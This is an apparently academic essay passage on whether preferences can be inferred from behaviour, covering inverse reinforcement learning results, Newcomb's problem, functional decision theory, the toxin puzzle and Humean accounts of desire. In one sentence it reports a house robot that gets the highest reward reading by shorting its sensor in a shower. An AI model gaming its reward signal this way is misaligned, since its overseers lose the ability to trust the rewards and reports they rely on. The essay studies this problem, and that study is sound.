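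Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which converting any compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds only a few characters. They admit that what counts as a few is a matter of intuition. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since a greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares the available acts. Designing a language in which human wants are easy to describe would build the designer's assumptions about people into the language.

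Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the indifferent planner does well, because it takes no longer than the policy itself. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivially simple part.

### What an assistant could lose

Suppose an assistant takes over H's buttons for ten turns and wants to do what H would like, but doesn't know which button H wants pressed. If it presses B(0) every time, it may get no reward for H. If it alternates, it gets exactly half the possible reward, and no strategy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which is valuable.

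Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that can't trust the rewards they observe. In one of its examples, a house robot gets the highest possible reading by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

*Regret* is the difference between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got. The proof takes a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and pairs it with its reverse, which gives 1 − r wherever the original gives r. Over t steps, a policy that scores g on the original scores t − g on the reverse. If M and m are the highest and lowest possible scores on the original, then

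regret on the original = M − g

regret on the reverse = (t − m) − (t − g) = g − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy on the original reward function. If we choose the original to make M − m as large as possible, then for any policy there is a reward function on which its regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have on any reward function.

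The argument applies to an assistant that learns from human behaviour because, by the first theorem, that behaviour is compatible with both reward functions. But the argument concerns only the worst case. An assistant with good reason to think one function more likely can expect to do better than half, though an assistant that confidently pursues the wrong function can lose everything.

### When the observer knows the decision rule

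*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the field of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Its methods usually assume that the agent always takes the best act, or that it tends to but makes random mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much an observer can learn under each assumption.

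Suppose a woman gives coffee a value of 2, tea 1 and water 0. If she always takes the best drink, she has coffee every day, and the observer never learns whether she prefers tea to water. Now suppose she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means she takes each drink with probability proportional to exp(β · value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1, she has coffee on 67% of days, tea on 24% and water on 9%. Because she sometimes makes mistakes, the observer can now rank all three drinks. He can also infer that the two gaps in value are equal, since coffee is about 2.7 times as likely as tea, and tea about 2.7 times as likely as water.

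Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If an agent is Boltzmann-rational, or if it seeks reward but also tries to keep its choices varied, all the reward functions that fit its policy rank every possible policy in the same order. If the agent is optimal, its behaviour reveals which policies are best but usually not how it ranks the rest.

These results apply only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Suppose a bus is on time half the time, and a woman takes it although she could walk, which has a value of 4 to her. Here are two reward functions that fit:

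| | On time | Late | Average at a 50% chance | Average at a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves punctuality | 1,005 | −995 | 5 | 25 |
| She hates punctuality | −995 | 1,005 | 5 | −15 |

As long as the chance of being on time is exactly 50%, both accounts give the bus an average value of 5, so no record of her journeys can distinguish them. If the bus becomes slightly more reliable, she will keep taking it if the first account is right and walk if the second is. Skalse and Abate prove that if the effects of acts change at all, reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can differ as much as possible in the new environment.

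For the same reason, a small error about the agent's circumstances can ruin the inference. If the observer thinks the chance is 50% when it is 51%, he expects someone who hates punctuality to take the bus. When she walks, he rules out her true reward function.

Errors about how an agent discounts the future can be just as serious. Suppose we change a reward function by adding 900 for opening a present and subtracting 1,000 a day later. For someone who values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's, this makes no difference, since 900 − 0.9 · 1,000 = 0. For someone who values them at 91%, it makes opening the present worse by 10. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where two functions 0.5 apart have almost nothing in common. They show that however small an error about the discount rate or the effects of acts is, the inferred reward function may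 not be within 0.5 of the true one.

Some errors about the decision rule are harmless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β and still rank all policies correctly. Even if the agent isn't Boltzmann-rational, the observer will identify the best policy, provided that the agent takes every act sometimes and the best act most often. The assumption that the agent is optimal doesn't tolerate such errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed rule is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the agent's.

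These are worst cases. In the bus example, the difference between an early and a late bus has to matter hundreds of times as much as the walk. An observer who can rule out such extreme values will make smaller errors, but he can't do so just by watching her take this bus. He may do better if he watches her take several different buses. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing an agent in several sufficiently different environments can guarantee correct predictions in new ones, even if the observer never fully identifies the agent's reward function.

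Other recent results describe limits that remain even when the observer makes generous assumptions. One arises when different goals can lead to the same act. Suppose a woman wants either tea in particular or any hot drink, in which case coffee would be just as good. An observer who thinks these goals equally likely and sees her choose tea over coffee should become two-thirds confident that she wants tea in particular. Assuming she makes fewer mistakes can't raise his confidence further, and if tea were the only hot drink on offer, he would learn nothing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this limit an inference ceiling.

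People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries many genres of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, he can do well by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. But they prove that no method can reliably recover how much she likes the other genres. If instead her choices are Boltzmann-rational given her current estimates of how much she likes each genre, and those estimates approach the truth, he can recover her values by counting how often she chooses each one.

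An observer who knows an agent's goal and its decision rule may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It correctly predicts the results of both treatments for its current patients. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease give the same predictions for the current patients but different predictions for patients on the second drug. On one model, the first treatment would help 20% of those patients and the second 80%. On the other, the first would help 80% and the second 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI uses can't predict which treatment it will choose.

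### Reading other people's minds

The strongest reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people infer one another's wants from behaviour all the time. If a man goes red in the face, shouts and swings his fist, onlookers conclude that he is angry and wants to hit someone, not that he wants peace and is very bad at keeping it. People largely agree in such judgements and use them to make successful predictions, so it seems that behaviour must be enough to infer what someone wants.

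Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree, they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and they can't have got these assumptions from behaviour alone. Armstrong suggests in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that these assumptions come from evolved machinery for empathy that all humans share. We use it to understand ourselves as well as others, which would explain why it predicts people so well. It works less reliably on things unlike us, as when people attributed thunder to an angry god.

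This seems right but incomplete. A woman may know from her own experience how anger feels and what it makes her want to do, but to apply this to the man she has to assume that he resembles her. The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), methods for inferring goals must either assume how people decide or learn it. The paper takes the second approach, training a system on examples of behaviour with known goals so that it can infer the goals of new people. This avoids the theorem, because the system learns from more than behaviour. But someone first has to determine the goals in the examples, perhaps with the same everyday judgement we were trying to explain.

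Armstrong and Mindermann call the shared assumptions *normative* and compare their result to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison only partly holds. An observer does need a standard of good reasoning to decide whether a choice was a mistake, but a Humean can accept such a standard, as with charity about beliefs, because it doesn't rank ultimate preferences. Finding out what someone wants is also different from deciding whether she ought to want it.

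### Unreal, relative or hidden

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we often predict things by taking the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Bellot and colleagues use the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, but physics is a better way to predict a planet's path.

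Armstrong distinguishes this from a *preference stance*, in which an observer attributes preferences to an agent in order to satisfy them, without assuming that the agent pursues them rationally. Predicting the agent's behaviour correctly doesn't show that the observer has attributed the right preferences. A superintelligent machine could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are perfectly rational, and Armstrong thinks this conclusion would not be wrong. He concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world.

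The theorem alone does not establish this, because it shows only that behaviour doesn't determine preferences, and other facts might. A commenter called Veedrac objected that we can represent temperature by numbers that go up or down as a room gets hotter, but it is still a fact that one room is hotter than another. Similarly, he argued, people really do like some things more than others, even though many reward functions can represent this. Armstrong answered that we have preferences in a subjective sense, which we can define using empathy and reflection, but that an outside observer without our empathy would have no reason to attribute them to us.

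Functionalism offers Veedrac some support. If a preference is a state that motivates an agent to act, the indifferent planner's reward function can't represent one, because it has no influence on what the agent does. The anti-greedy pair gets the direction of motivation wrong. If something in an agent reliably leads it towards money, a functionalist would call that state a desire for money, not a hatred of money combined with a tendency to act against that hatred. These conclusions depend on an assumption that behaviour doesn't supply, but it concerns what "preference" means rather than which goals are likely or good.

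Functionalists can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. If she calls and her hand is better, she wins the money. She calls. She may want the money and think that her cards are good enough, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he will. Suppose her choice comes from one of two programs:

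| | What the program uses to estimate Alice's chance of winning | When it calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Her cards and the cards on the table | If the chance is above 50% |
| Alice wants Bob to win | Bob's behaviour | If the chance is below 50% |

Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who could read the code would know which Alice it described. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the person reading the code would have to be sure that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents it, which would be much harder to establish in a brain. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it suggests that Alice has a real preference that is hard to detect.

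The answer can differ for other agents. We know H's complete program, and nothing in it compares outcomes or moves H towards one of them, so the commenter who compared H to a pen seems right that it has no preferences. If the chess program lowers its estimate of a bishop's value after losing games, it was probably trying to win. If it never changes the estimate, and nothing else in the program distinguishes valuing bishops for their own sake from overestimating their usefulness, there may be no fact about which it is doing, and the answer would depend on the interpreter. Human wants may include all three kinds of case.

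The stranger at the boxes is probably more like Alice. She may want money and follow the evidential rule, or she may follow the causal rule and not want to look greedy. To find out which, the observer can arrange for her to choose again where nobody will learn what she did. If she now takes both boxes, she was probably worried about her reputation. This test assumes that she wants the same things and reasons the same way when she is alone. Nothing she does at the boxes can prove that, but the observer may have good evidence for it from what he knows about other people.

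## Setting preferences to produce a wanted behaviour

A designer reverses the observer's task by starting with a decision rule and looking for preferences that would make an agent following that rule do what the designer wants. In Newcomb's problem, we can calculate how strong those preferences must be.

### The price of each choice

Suppose a designer wants an agent that follows the causal rule to take only the closed box. Let the agent's utility be the number of dollars it gets, plus a bonus b if it leaves the open box behind. Let q be the probability it gives to the closed box being full. Since its choice has no effect on the contents, q is the same for both acts:

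one box: q · 1,000,000 + b

both boxes: q · 1,000,000 + 1,000

The agent takes one box if b is above 1,000, whatever q is.

It takes a much stronger preference to make an evidential agent take both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent's expected winnings are

one box: 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,001,000 = 11,000

so it must value taking both at more than 979,000. The figure falls as the predictor gets worse. If the predictor is right with probability r, the bonus must exceed (2r − 1) · 1,000,000 − 1,000, which is 199,000 for a predictor that is right 60% of the time and zero for one that is right 50.05% of the time.

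A large enough bonus will make an agent choose any given act under either rule, as long as the other payoffs are bounded. If m and M are the lowest and highest utilities that any act could lead to before the bonus, then adding more than M − m to every outcome of the wanted act is enough.

1. Every outcome of the wanted act now has a utility above M.
2. Both rules value an act at a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, with weights that add up to 1. So the wanted act has a value above M.
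3. Every outcome of any other act has a utility of at most M, so no other act has a value above M.

The causal and evidential rules use different weights, but the proof works for any weights. In Newcomb's problem the payoffs run from 0 to 1,001,000, so a bonus of 1,001,001 is enough to make either choice the better one, under either rule and with any predictor. Without a limit on payoffs the method can fail, because some gambles have infinite expected utility and no finite bonus can make another option better than them.

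The bonus is a preference about the act, so the designer can use it only if descriptions of outcomes can mention the act. If the designer can set only how much the agent values each sum of money, and the agent always prefers more money to less, a causal agent will still take both boxes, as we saw with the stranger.

An evidential agent is easier to adjust. Suppose $1,000 has a utility of 1, $1 million has a utility of v, and another $1,000 makes almost no difference to a millionaire. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 0.99v, and taking both has an expected utility of about 0.99 + 0.01v, so the agent takes both if v is below about 1.01. An evidential agent that values $1 million only 1% more than $1,000 will thus take both boxes, even if it has no preferences about the boxes themselves.

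### Changing the stakes

Suppose an observer meets two agents that both take only the closed box. One follows the causal rule and values leaving the open box behind at $1,500. The other follows the evidential rule and wants only money. The observer can tell them apart by putting $2,000 in the open box. The causal agent switches to taking both boxes, because leaving the open box behind is worth less than $2,000 to it. The evidential agent still takes only the closed box, because it expects $990,000 from doing so and $12,000 from taking both. It would switch only if the open box held more than $980,000.

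A causal agent with a taste worth $980,000 would switch at the same point. To distinguish this agent from an evidential one, the observer has to change the predictor, for example by replacing it with a coin toss. An evidential agent then expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both, so it takes both, while the causal agent still leaves the open box behind.

| Open box | Predictor is right | Causal, taste worth $1,500 | Causal, taste worth $980,000 | Evidential, wants only money |
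|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 99% | One box | One box | One box |
| $2,000 | 99% | Both | One box | One box |
| $990,000 | 99% | Both | Both | Both |
| $1,000 | 50% | One box | One box | Both |

A designer who foresaw these tests could still build a causal agent that passes them all. If a full closed box holds C dollars, the agent needs a preference for not taking the open box worth (2r − 1) · C dollars. It will then switch exactly when the evidential agent does. Outside Newcomb's problem, the designer can calculate the expected utility an evidential agent would give each act and have the causal agent assign that number to every outcome of the act. The causal rule then ranks the acts as the evidential rule would.

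No record of choices can distinguish these two agents, but the causal one needs odd preferences. It must enjoy leaving money behind in exact proportion to the prize in the other box, and enjoy it less whenever it learns that the predictor has made mistakes, so its utilities have to depend on its beliefs about the predictor. The designer has copied the evidential rule into the agent's preferences. An observer who saw this pattern in a person would do better to conclude that she follows the evidential rule and likes money.

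### Whether the dispute is about preferences

If different preferences can make up for a different rule, perhaps people who disagree about Newcomb's problem merely want different things. A blog post called *Decision Theory Anti-realism* reaches a related conclusion in a different way. It denies that there is a fact about which decision theory is better, because "better" can mean several things. If a miracle overrode an agent's programming at the moment of choice, the agent would do better by following the causal rule, since the boxes are already full or empty. But among actual agents, those who choose as the evidential rule recommends end up richer. We might also ask what a programmer should write. The post argues that once we specify which question we mean, there is nothing left to debate.

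This argument concerns the purposes of the people comparing the theories, which may differ from the preferences of the agents who use them. One reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* connected the two by pointing out that agents can also have preferences about how they decide. Some might dislike risky decisions or complicated calculations, so the best approach would vary from agent to agent. Another reader doubted the post's conclusion, arguing that people before modern chemistry had several ways of classifying materials, each useful for something, and could easily have concluded that none was best.

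The main objection is that we can compare decision theories only if we hold utilities fixed. The title of LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs* states this principle. Decision theory is supposed to help agents win, not determine what counts as winning. Suppose two advisers know that their client wants only money, and agree about the predictor's record, but one advises her to take only the closed box and the other advises her to take both. Learning more about her tastes won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about those. If she adds that she would pay $5,000 not to look greedy, both will advise her to take one box, but she has given them a different problem.

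This is a good reply to the idea that the dispute is about preferences. The bonus argument proves that agents with different rules can behave alike, which makes it hard for an observer to tell which rule an agent follows, but the two advisers still disagree about what this client should do. The anti-realist can maintain that the advisers are answering different questions, one about the best act now that the boxes are in place and the other about which choosers get rich. But the difference between those questions has nothing to do with what the client wants.

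### Blackmail and functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third rule, *functional decision theory*. An agent following it asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer, including when someone else runs or simulates that procedure to predict the agent. If the predictor does this, the agent takes only the closed box.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published the objections he had made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He imagines someone with a secret that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay asks him for $1. The victim is certain he will never face such a situation again. Under their rule he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay, since it is too late to choose not to be blackmailed.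 Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its answer from premises the other would accept.

Schwarz agrees that it is often useful to be the sort of agent who refuses blackmail, but he points out that a causal agent with enough pride will refuse too. If ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $100,000, the victim needs to value defiance at more than $99,999. Blackmailers who can see this will mostly leave the victim alone.

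Schwarz's other example is a prisoner whose accomplice is her clone. Here are their sentences in years, with hers first:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0 |
| She confesses | 0 and 10 | 5 and 5 |

If she cares only about her own sentence and follows the causal rule, she confesses. So does the clone, and they serve five years each. If she cares as much about the clone's sentence as about her own, she compares their combined sentences. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years whatever she does, so she can't do worse by staying silent.

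For a world like ours, Schwarz would therefore build a causal agent that cares about others. He concedes that it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says that such situations practically never arise. (A taste for leaving open boxes behind would change that as well, though it would have few other uses.)

A defender of functional decision theory can reply that Schwarz has replaced the problems instead of solving them. The question was what a selfish prisoner should do, but he describes an unselfish one. He also needs a new desire for each case, while Yudkowsky and Soares need only one rule. This is a fair argument about which theory is correct, and it relies on the same principle of holding utilities fixed. But Schwarz was asking whether evolution should have favoured agents who make the supposedly irrational choices, and evolution, like a designer, can change what agents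 want.

The two methods also have different side effects. The proud man will refuse even a blackmailer who threatens everyone without trying to predict how they will respond, and lose $100,000 to save a dollar. An agent using functional decision theory will pay this blackmailer, because refusing would not have prevented the threat. A designer could limit the man's pride to blackmailers it would have deterred, but this again copies the rule into the preferences.

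Functional decision theory can have worse side effects. In MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, you must take one of two boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because it simulated you and predicted that you would take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory implies that you should take Left, since people who would do so save $100 and almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each choice will lead to, you should make the better one. To make a causal agent take Left, a designer would have to make it care more about taking Left than about its own life.

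Abram Demski answered that we should judge the choice by the probabilities before the prediction. By that standard, being disposed to take Left is worth it unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks this changes the subject from acts to agents. He would assess the two separately, so being someone who cooperates or refuses blackmail can be best even if a particular act of cooperating or refusing is a mistake. Separating the two seems a better response to the many meanings of "better" than abandoning them all, because an adviser and a designer can then each answer their own question correctly.

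### The toxin puzzle

So far, a designer has set the agent's preferences. An agent that sees the advantage of being proud, or of liking to leave boxes behind, might want to give itself those preferences.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes the best-known test of whether people can set their preferences to produce a wanted behaviour. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and by the afternoon you will already know whether you have been paid.

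You can't intend to drink it if you are planning to change your mind later. You could hire someone to kill you unless you drink, or sign a contract to give all your money to a party you hate if you don't, but the billionaire's terms forbid such incentives. They also forbid hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. So although the money gives you a strong reason to intend to drink, you will have no reason to drink when the time comes.

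Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". They are dispositions to act that depend on reasons for the act, so you can't form one just because having it would benefit you. He had described a similar conflict in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), where a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate.

A suitable preference would solve Kavka's toxin puzzle. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from promises they make to themselves, and stipulates that you are not one of them. If a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $5,000, a desire to drink this particular toxin that is worth $5,001 to you would let you intend to drink it, collect the million and then drink it willingly.

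### Gauthier's change of rule

The philosopher David Gauthier held that you should drink the toxin without any such desire. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours in two weeks, and then I am retiring to Florida. You will help me only if I sincerely assure you that I will help you in return, and you can tell when I am lying. If I know I will have no reason to help you once my crops are in, I can't give the assurance, and we both harvest alone.

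Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well our lives go when we use them, including what they make possible. A way of deliberating that lets you give sincere assurances is better than one that does not. Roughly, he thinks you should carry out a plan if you will then be better off than if you had never made it. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so on his view you should drink the toxin.

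Gauthier replies to people who find this mad that they would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this would earn them the million. He argues that it is more sensible to resolve to drink and get a good night's sleep. But the couch takes away your choice in the morning, while after a resolution you can still decide not to drink. His comparison shows that being able to bind yourself by a resolution would be valuable, and someone who thinks you have no reason to drink once you have the money can agree with that.

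Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence, but he later saw that his test counts against most threats. If a threat fails, carrying it out leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. He allows threats that belong to a worthwhile policy. For example, a firm may retaliate at a loss against a rival's price cut if it is still better off than it would have been without the policy. This exception doesn't cover a threat that would be disastrous to carry out, so a rational agent could not sincerely make one, even if it would almost certainly work.

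Gauthier's test can also prevent useful assurances. Suppose helping each other will be worth 8 to me with a probability of 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. I expect 0.8 · 8 = 6.4 from a firm agreement, so I want one. But if helping each other turns out to be worth 0 to me, then by the test I should not keep the agreement. Your payoff is 10 if I return your help, 0 if I don't, and 9 if you never help me. Knowing how I deliberate, you expect only 0.8 · 10 = 8 from helping me, which is less than 9, so you refuse. Here too, Gauthier's remedy is a general policy of keeping assurances.

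Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against inferring that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. In his example, you and I are on a desert island, and you keep threatening to blow us both up unless I serve you. I become someone who always ignores threats, and you stop because you can see this. Then, in a lapse, you threaten to kill us both unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for me to ignore this threat, but later revised his view. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, retells the story and concludes that a disposition can be worth having even when it would be foolish to act on it.

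### MacIntosh's change of preference

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, keeps the rule that rational agents maximise expected utility and has the agent revise its preferences. Suppose a nation wants as little harm as possible, and its enemy will attack unless the nation really would retaliate, even though retaliating would only add to the harm. MacIntosh argues that the nation should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. In his example, this preference has a 99% chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 1% chance of leading to 100 units of harm, which gives an expected benefit of 99 − 1 = 98 (he prints 97.9). Refusing to retaliate avoids only the 50 units that retaliation would cause. If the enemy attacks anyway, the nation retaliates because it now wants to, which is rational given its new preferences.

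MacIntosh argues that an agent can have instrumental reasons for acquiring an ultimate preference. The nation adopted its new preference because having it helped deter an attack, but it now prefers retaliation for its own sake. The preference therefore need not lapse after an attack, even though it no longer serves any purpose.

He also recommends changing preferences as little as possible. The nation should want to retaliate only against attackers whom its readiness could have deterred. The person with the toxin should want nausea only when she had to commit herself to it to get the million, and she will go on avoiding any other nausea.

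| | What changes | Toxin | A failed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Nothing | You don't drink it, and can't form the intention | You don't carry it out |
| Gauthier in 1994 | How you deliberate | You drink it | You carry it out only as part of a policy that is still worthwhile |
| MacIntosh | What you want | You drink it | You carry it out if the other side could have been deterred |

Kavka thought that someone who hates harm could at best have someone or something alter her, and that the result would be a corrupted version of herself. MacIntosh agrees that a person who ends up acting against her own preferences or with false beliefs has been corrupted. But the person he describes has consistent preferences, acts on them and sees the facts clearly, and her old preferences recommended the change. This is a good answer if rationality only means serving the preferences one has at the time.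 It also means that someone can become rationally willing to kill millions for no further purpose.

MacIntosh's solution also requires that a desire acquired for profit gives its owner a reason to act. According to *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (Shemmer 2020), the philosopher Elijah Millgram denies that desires provide reasons without support from some other fact. If he is right, you could make yourself want to drink the toxin and still have no reason to drink it.

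### Control over desire

It's doubtful that people can change their desires in this way. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), note that decision theorists have mostly assumed that preferences are fixed, although people's most basic wants sometimes change without their learning anything new. But this doesn't mean that people can change their wants when it suits them.

MacIntosh distinguishes a *voluntary* change, which happens because you want it to, from a *direct* one, which happens as soon as you see good grounds for it. Beliefs change directly. When you see rain, you believe that it is raining without deciding to. MacIntosh doesn't claim that people can change their preferences voluntarily, but he thinks an ideally rational person's preferences would change directly once she saw the advantage of changing them.

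The million dollars is a reason to want to *have* the desire to drink, but it isn't obvious how this could produce the desire itself. MacIntosh replies that in such situations the benefit of preferring something is a reason to prefer it, but this is just what his critics deny. The comparison with belief doesn't help him much, because offering people money to believe something false doesn't usually make them believe it. He answers that believing for money violates a standard of evidence, while wanting for money violates no similar standard. Even if he is right, this doesn't explain how the new desire would arise. He accepts that actual people may be incapable of the change, and that some would need a burdensome process such as conditioning, in which case they should weigh that burden against the benefit.

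Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* describes what goes wrong if we evaluate acts as though desires were under voluntary control. Suppose you are afraid of heights and stay away from a cliff edge. If you had gone to the edge, you would presumably not have been afraid. Say the view is worth 10 to a person without fear, going there in fear is worth −20, and staying away is worth 0. If we let your desires vary with the act, going to the edge is worth 10 and you should go, which is clearly bad advice for someone who is terrified. If we hold your desires fixed, going is worth −20 and you should stay away, which is the right answer. But we then have to imagine you walking to the edge for no good reason, perhaps through a fault in your brain. Schwarz does not know how to avoid both problems.

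An agent can still treat a change of desire as an option if some act, such as taking a pill, would cause it. If a pill made people want to leave open boxes behind, and a predictor could tell who had taken it, a causal agent that wants only money should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the pill before the prediction. Taking it would raise the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Once the predictor has filled the closed box or left it empty, the agent should refuse even a free pill, because the new desire would cost it $1,000.

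## Judging an ultimate preference by the agent's other attitudes

An observer who knows what someone wants for its own sake may still think she should not want it, whether she grew up wanting it or took a pill to acquire the desire. On the Humean view, reason gives him no grounds for criticising the preference taken alone. But he can compare it with her beliefs and her other wants, and Humeans disagree about how much criticism this allows.

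### Hume's argument

The view goes back to Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought that reason only traces relations among ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. Neither activity moves anyone to act without a desire. For example, a merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt.

Hume's further argument has three steps:

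1. A thing can conflict with reason only if it represents something, because the conflict is a mismatch between a representation and what it represents.
2. A passion, which for Hume includes any desire, represents nothing. An angry man is simply in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall.
3. So no passion can conflict with reason.

Hume accepted that, on his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. He also accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is a lesser good to a greater one.

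The second step looks too strong, since people are usually angry *at* someone. But Hume needs only the weaker claim that wanting something is not believing anything to be true. A farmer who wants rain and a farmer who expects it are both thinking about rain, but only the one who expects it is wrong if the day stays dry.

The first step is harder to defend. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, describes a gambler who cares only about winning and knows that the events he bets on are independent, but bets in a way that would make sense only if they were connected. His bet is irrational even though he has no false belief, so something can be contrary to reason without misrepresenting anything. Hubin therefore rejects Hume's argument but keeps its conclusion about ultimate desires, because the gambler's bet is irrational only as a means to winning.

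### Sugden's reading

Most modern Humeans would criticise the gambler as Hubin does, but the economist Robert Sugden thinks Hume himself would not. Sugden (2006) argues in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* that Hume denied that actions can be rational at all, and that Hume's theory is complete without the concept of rational action. Hume let people call an action unreasonable when it results from a false belief, but only as a loose way of speaking. Sugden's reading conflicts with the common one, in which Hume holds that a choice is rational if it best satisfies the chooser's desires, given her beliefs.

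In a later paper, *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* (Sugden 2021), he explains why consistency conditions have no place in such a theory. Hume treated desires as feelings, which arise, cause other feelings and fade. If preferences were like statements, someone whose preferences run in a circle would be doing something like contradicting herself, but it isn't clear what error a person with clashing feelings has made.

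Broome argued that Humeans cannot consistently require preferences to be transitive. If Sugden is right, Hume never tried to require this, so the criticisms below come from later Humeans, who want a theory of what people have reason to do. Hubin calls his own view neo-Humean to distinguish it from Hume's.

### When an ultimate desire would be irrational

Hubin calls a desire *basic* if no other desire, combined with a belief, currently motivates it. His basic desires are what we have been calling ultimate preferences, except that a preference compares two things. A desire can be basic however it arose. For example, someone who associates taps with cool drinks may come to want to turn on taps for its own sake.

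A basic desire is *intrinsically irrational*, in Hubin's sense, only if its irrationality does not depend on anything outside the desire, such as the agent's beliefs or other desires. So nobody can show that a desire is intrinsically irrational by comparing it with the agent's other attitudes. The comparison might still show that the desire is what Hubin calls *rationally impotent*, meaning that it gives the agent no reason to act on it. In 1991 he argued that no basic desire is impotent, leaving aside desires for logically impossible things.

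It is easy to criticise a basic desire for interfering with the agent's other ends, but this criticism doesn't stop the desire from giving her reasons to act. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. Achieving it would take so much effort that she would have to give up all her other ends. She knows it is hopeless, but she keeps trying as long as she has the desire. She therefore has good reason to get rid of the desire if she can, but this reason comes entirely from her other ends. If an easy way to mend the relationship turned up tomorrow, her desire would still give her a reason to take it.

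### False beliefs

A desire can also depend on a false belief. In Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003), Gil wants the attention of Gwendolyn, who likes muscular men. He wants to buy a body-building course advertised in a comic book because he believes it will give him muscles, but it won't. A friend who knew this would advise him not to buy it. The friend would accept Gil's ends and correct his belief, which is what people usually want from practical advice.

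The advice would be correct even if Gil had good evidence for the course, in which case buying it would be a reasonable mistake. Either way, the fault lies in his derived desire to buy the course, and nothing the friend knows about the course counts against wanting Gwendolyn's attention.

The same is true of more alarming preferences. If a man would rather the world ended than scratch his finger because he expects a better world to replace it, we can argue with him about what would happen. But if he knows exactly what would be lost and still has the preference, he has made no mistake about the facts.

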